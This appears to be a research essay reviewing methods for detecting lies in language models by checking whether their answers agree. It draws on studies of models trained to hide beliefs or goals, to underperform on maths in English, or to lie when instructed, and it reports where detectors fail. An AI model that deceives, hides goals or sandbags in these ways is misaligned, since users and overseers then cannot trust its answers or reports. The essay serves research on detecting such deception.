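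The check is most likely to catch a model that lies only when it recognises a sensitive question. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user was female and others to believe that the user was male, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one model trained to believe the user was female replied that it had no information. But when the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. On new tasks that made gender relevant, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B relied on their trained belief 78 percent of the time on average.

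This kind of indirect question isn't an equivalent decomposition. French often requires a speaker to choose a gender, so even a model with no belief about the user's gender would have to choose one. A single feminine ending doesn't contradict the model's denial, although a strong preference for one gender across many translations would be suspicious.

A clearer example is another model from Cooney and colleagues, which deliberately did badly on maths questions in English but answered normally in other languages. A problem has the same answer in English and French, so comparing the model's answers in the two languages would expose many of its false ones. Comparing two English breakdowns might not, because the model could do badly on both. The researchers didn't test either comparison as a lie detector.

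A sub-question such as "How many exits do the rules require?" may reveal its purpose even in a separate conversation. Questions about a model's own goals are especially hard to disguise, because few innocent sub-questions would together answer "Do you have a hidden goal?"

### What happens when people lie

In experiments using ordinary interviews, adults who lied were usually at least as consistent as those who told the truth. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2014) reviews this research and finds little support for using consistency as a general guide to whether someone is lying, although police officers and the public widely believe that liars contradict themselves. One explanation is that liars prepare a story and repeat it, while truthful people reconstruct events from memory, so their accounts change a little each time.

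In one study, six pairs of people visited a zoo and six other pairs made up a visit together. When researchers interviewed everyone separately, partners in the lying pairs agreed with each other more than partners in the truthful pairs did.

Vredeveldt and colleagues measured how informative consistency was by dividing its rate among truth-tellers by its rate among liars. A ratio of 1 means consistency gives no information. The ratios ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 across studies, so consistency at most doubled the odds that someone was telling the truth. The corresponding ratio for inconsistency as a sign of lying reached 8.4, but all the high values came from artificial experiments or interviews designed to be mentally demanding.

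Unexpected questions expose lies better because liars can't rehearse the answers. Researchers interviewed pairs who had eaten lunch together and pairs who had only invented a lunch. The lying partners' answers matched about as well as the truthful partners' on expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, but conflicted more on unexpected ones, such as who finished eating first. Across studies, though, unexpected questions produced only small to medium differences between liars and truth-tellers. A later thesis, *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, found that liars try to keep their statements consistent unless the interviewer uses special techniques. Knowing the event well helped both liars and truth-tellers to be consistent.

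Withholding evidence until late in the interview was more effective. Suspects who don't know what the interviewer knows may deny something that the evidence proves. Police trainees who had learned this technique were right 85 percent of the time about whether suspects were lying, compared with 56 percent for untrained colleagues. The technique checks a suspect's story against outside facts, just as someone testing a model can check its answers against a sample of known answers.

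These results may not carry over to real suspects, since most participants were students whom the experimenters had told to lie. They carry over to models even less directly. A model in a new conversation can't remember its earlier story, so it can't use the human liar's main strategy of repeating it. But copies of a model with the same training or instructions resemble suspects who have agreed on a story beforehand. Honest models also contradict themselves for reasons people don't share, such as random sampling.

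### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for another sign of lying, in a model's answers to unrelated questions. After a possible lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one. Some concerned lying, some were simple factual questions, and some had no clear answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A simple classifier then estimated from the replies whether the model had lied.

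The classifier was trained on lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to produce. It had an AUROC above 0.99 on new topics and 0.76 in role-playing scenarios, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed, where the model had a reason to lie but was not told to. In two tests where the prompt steered the model towards a wrong answer, the classifier scored only 0.42 and 0.69.

Unlike a disagreement check, this method could distinguish some lies from errors. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying. It seems to have detected whether the model was disposed to lie, since its scores closely tracked how often the model lied in later answers. This is a weakness if a model lies once and then stops. When two prompts made GPT-3.5 lie mostly on the first question, the classifier that used only factual questions missed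 the lies completely, while the one that used all 48 questions gave an average probability of lying of 58 percent.

Cooney and colleagues retested the method on newer models, along with two kinds of truth probe. They first used models prompted to lie, then 13 models they had trained to hide a belief or behaviour. To check that the trained models held the hidden belief, they kept only answers where it appeared in the model's written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

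| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Asking unrelated questions also worked poorly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. So training wasn't the only problem, and the method may not work on this type of lie at all. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the way the answers were selected favoured it. Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained more complex probes on a much larger set of examples and got strong results on the same kind of hidden-goal denials.

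### Asking liars again

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, tested whether models could maintain a lie. They told models to deceive the user consistently, then asked 600 trivia, translation and maths questions. After each lie, the model did an unrelated task and answered a follow-up question, which paraphrased the original question for trivia and built on the false answer for translation and maths.

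OpenAI's o1 lied again in 91 percent of the follow-ups, and 75 percent of those second lies were consistent with the first. Its answers therefore agreed about 69 percent of the time, and comparing them would have exposed the lie in the other 31 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B lied again only 7 to 8 percent of the time, so comparing their answers would have exposed at least 95 percent of their lies.

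The high rate for the last two models may reflect how well they followed instructions more than how hard it is to lie, because they largely stopped trying to deceive after the first answer. All of the follow-ups were also in the same conversation, so a model could see its earlier lie. Separate conversations would make it harder to match that lie, unless the model derived the same false answer each time.

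Pacchiardi and colleagues saw similar reversals in informal tests of GPT-3.5. When they told the model it could stop lying and asked again, it often gave the true answer. After a few unrelated questions, it did so only sometimes, and it kept lying if the original prompt had made it think through its lies before answering. It never admitted lying and could often give a reasonable explanation for the change. They concluded that inconsistency "is not always strong evidence for lying behaviour".

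### The nearest test of decomposition

Wu and colleagues came closest to using a decomposition to look for deception. They gave 16 models a list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. In the critical questions, one link was missing, so the answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the chain that contained the same gap. A model that answered yes to the long question and no to the short one had contradicted itself, because the first person could reach the last only by crossing that gap.

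Wu and colleagues treat the short answer as the model's belief and the long answer as what it chose to express. They acknowledge that a model could also contradict itself by guessing when a question is too hard, so they measured whether each model leaned towards completing chains or breaking them. They used reversed questions to cancel out any general preference for "yes" or "no". Models that contradicted themselves more also tended to lean more strongly in one direction, which they interpret as evidence of deception.

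The results fit a limit on ability at least as well as they fit lying. Contradictions became more common as the chains grew longer, and they began at 5 people for the weaker phi-4 but at 20 for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that fails to follow a long chain and falls back on a default, such as treating the chain as complete, would contradict itself and lean in one direction without lying.

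Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the models a reason to agree falsely. Both models leaned further towards yes, but their rate of contradictions barely changed. If contradictions were a good sign of deception, they should have increased here.

None of these experiments tested equivalent decompositions on models known to be lying. In such a test, researchers would ask each model the whole question and the sub-questions in separate conversations, and verify independently what the model believes. The questions could come from a program like *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which turns a model's explanation into yes-or-no questions and predicts how the model should answer them if the explanation is consistent. Researchers would also have to include the same model's honest errors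 on questions of similar difficulty. If lies and honest errors led to disagreement equally often, disagreement would show that something was wrong but would not be evidence of dishonesty.
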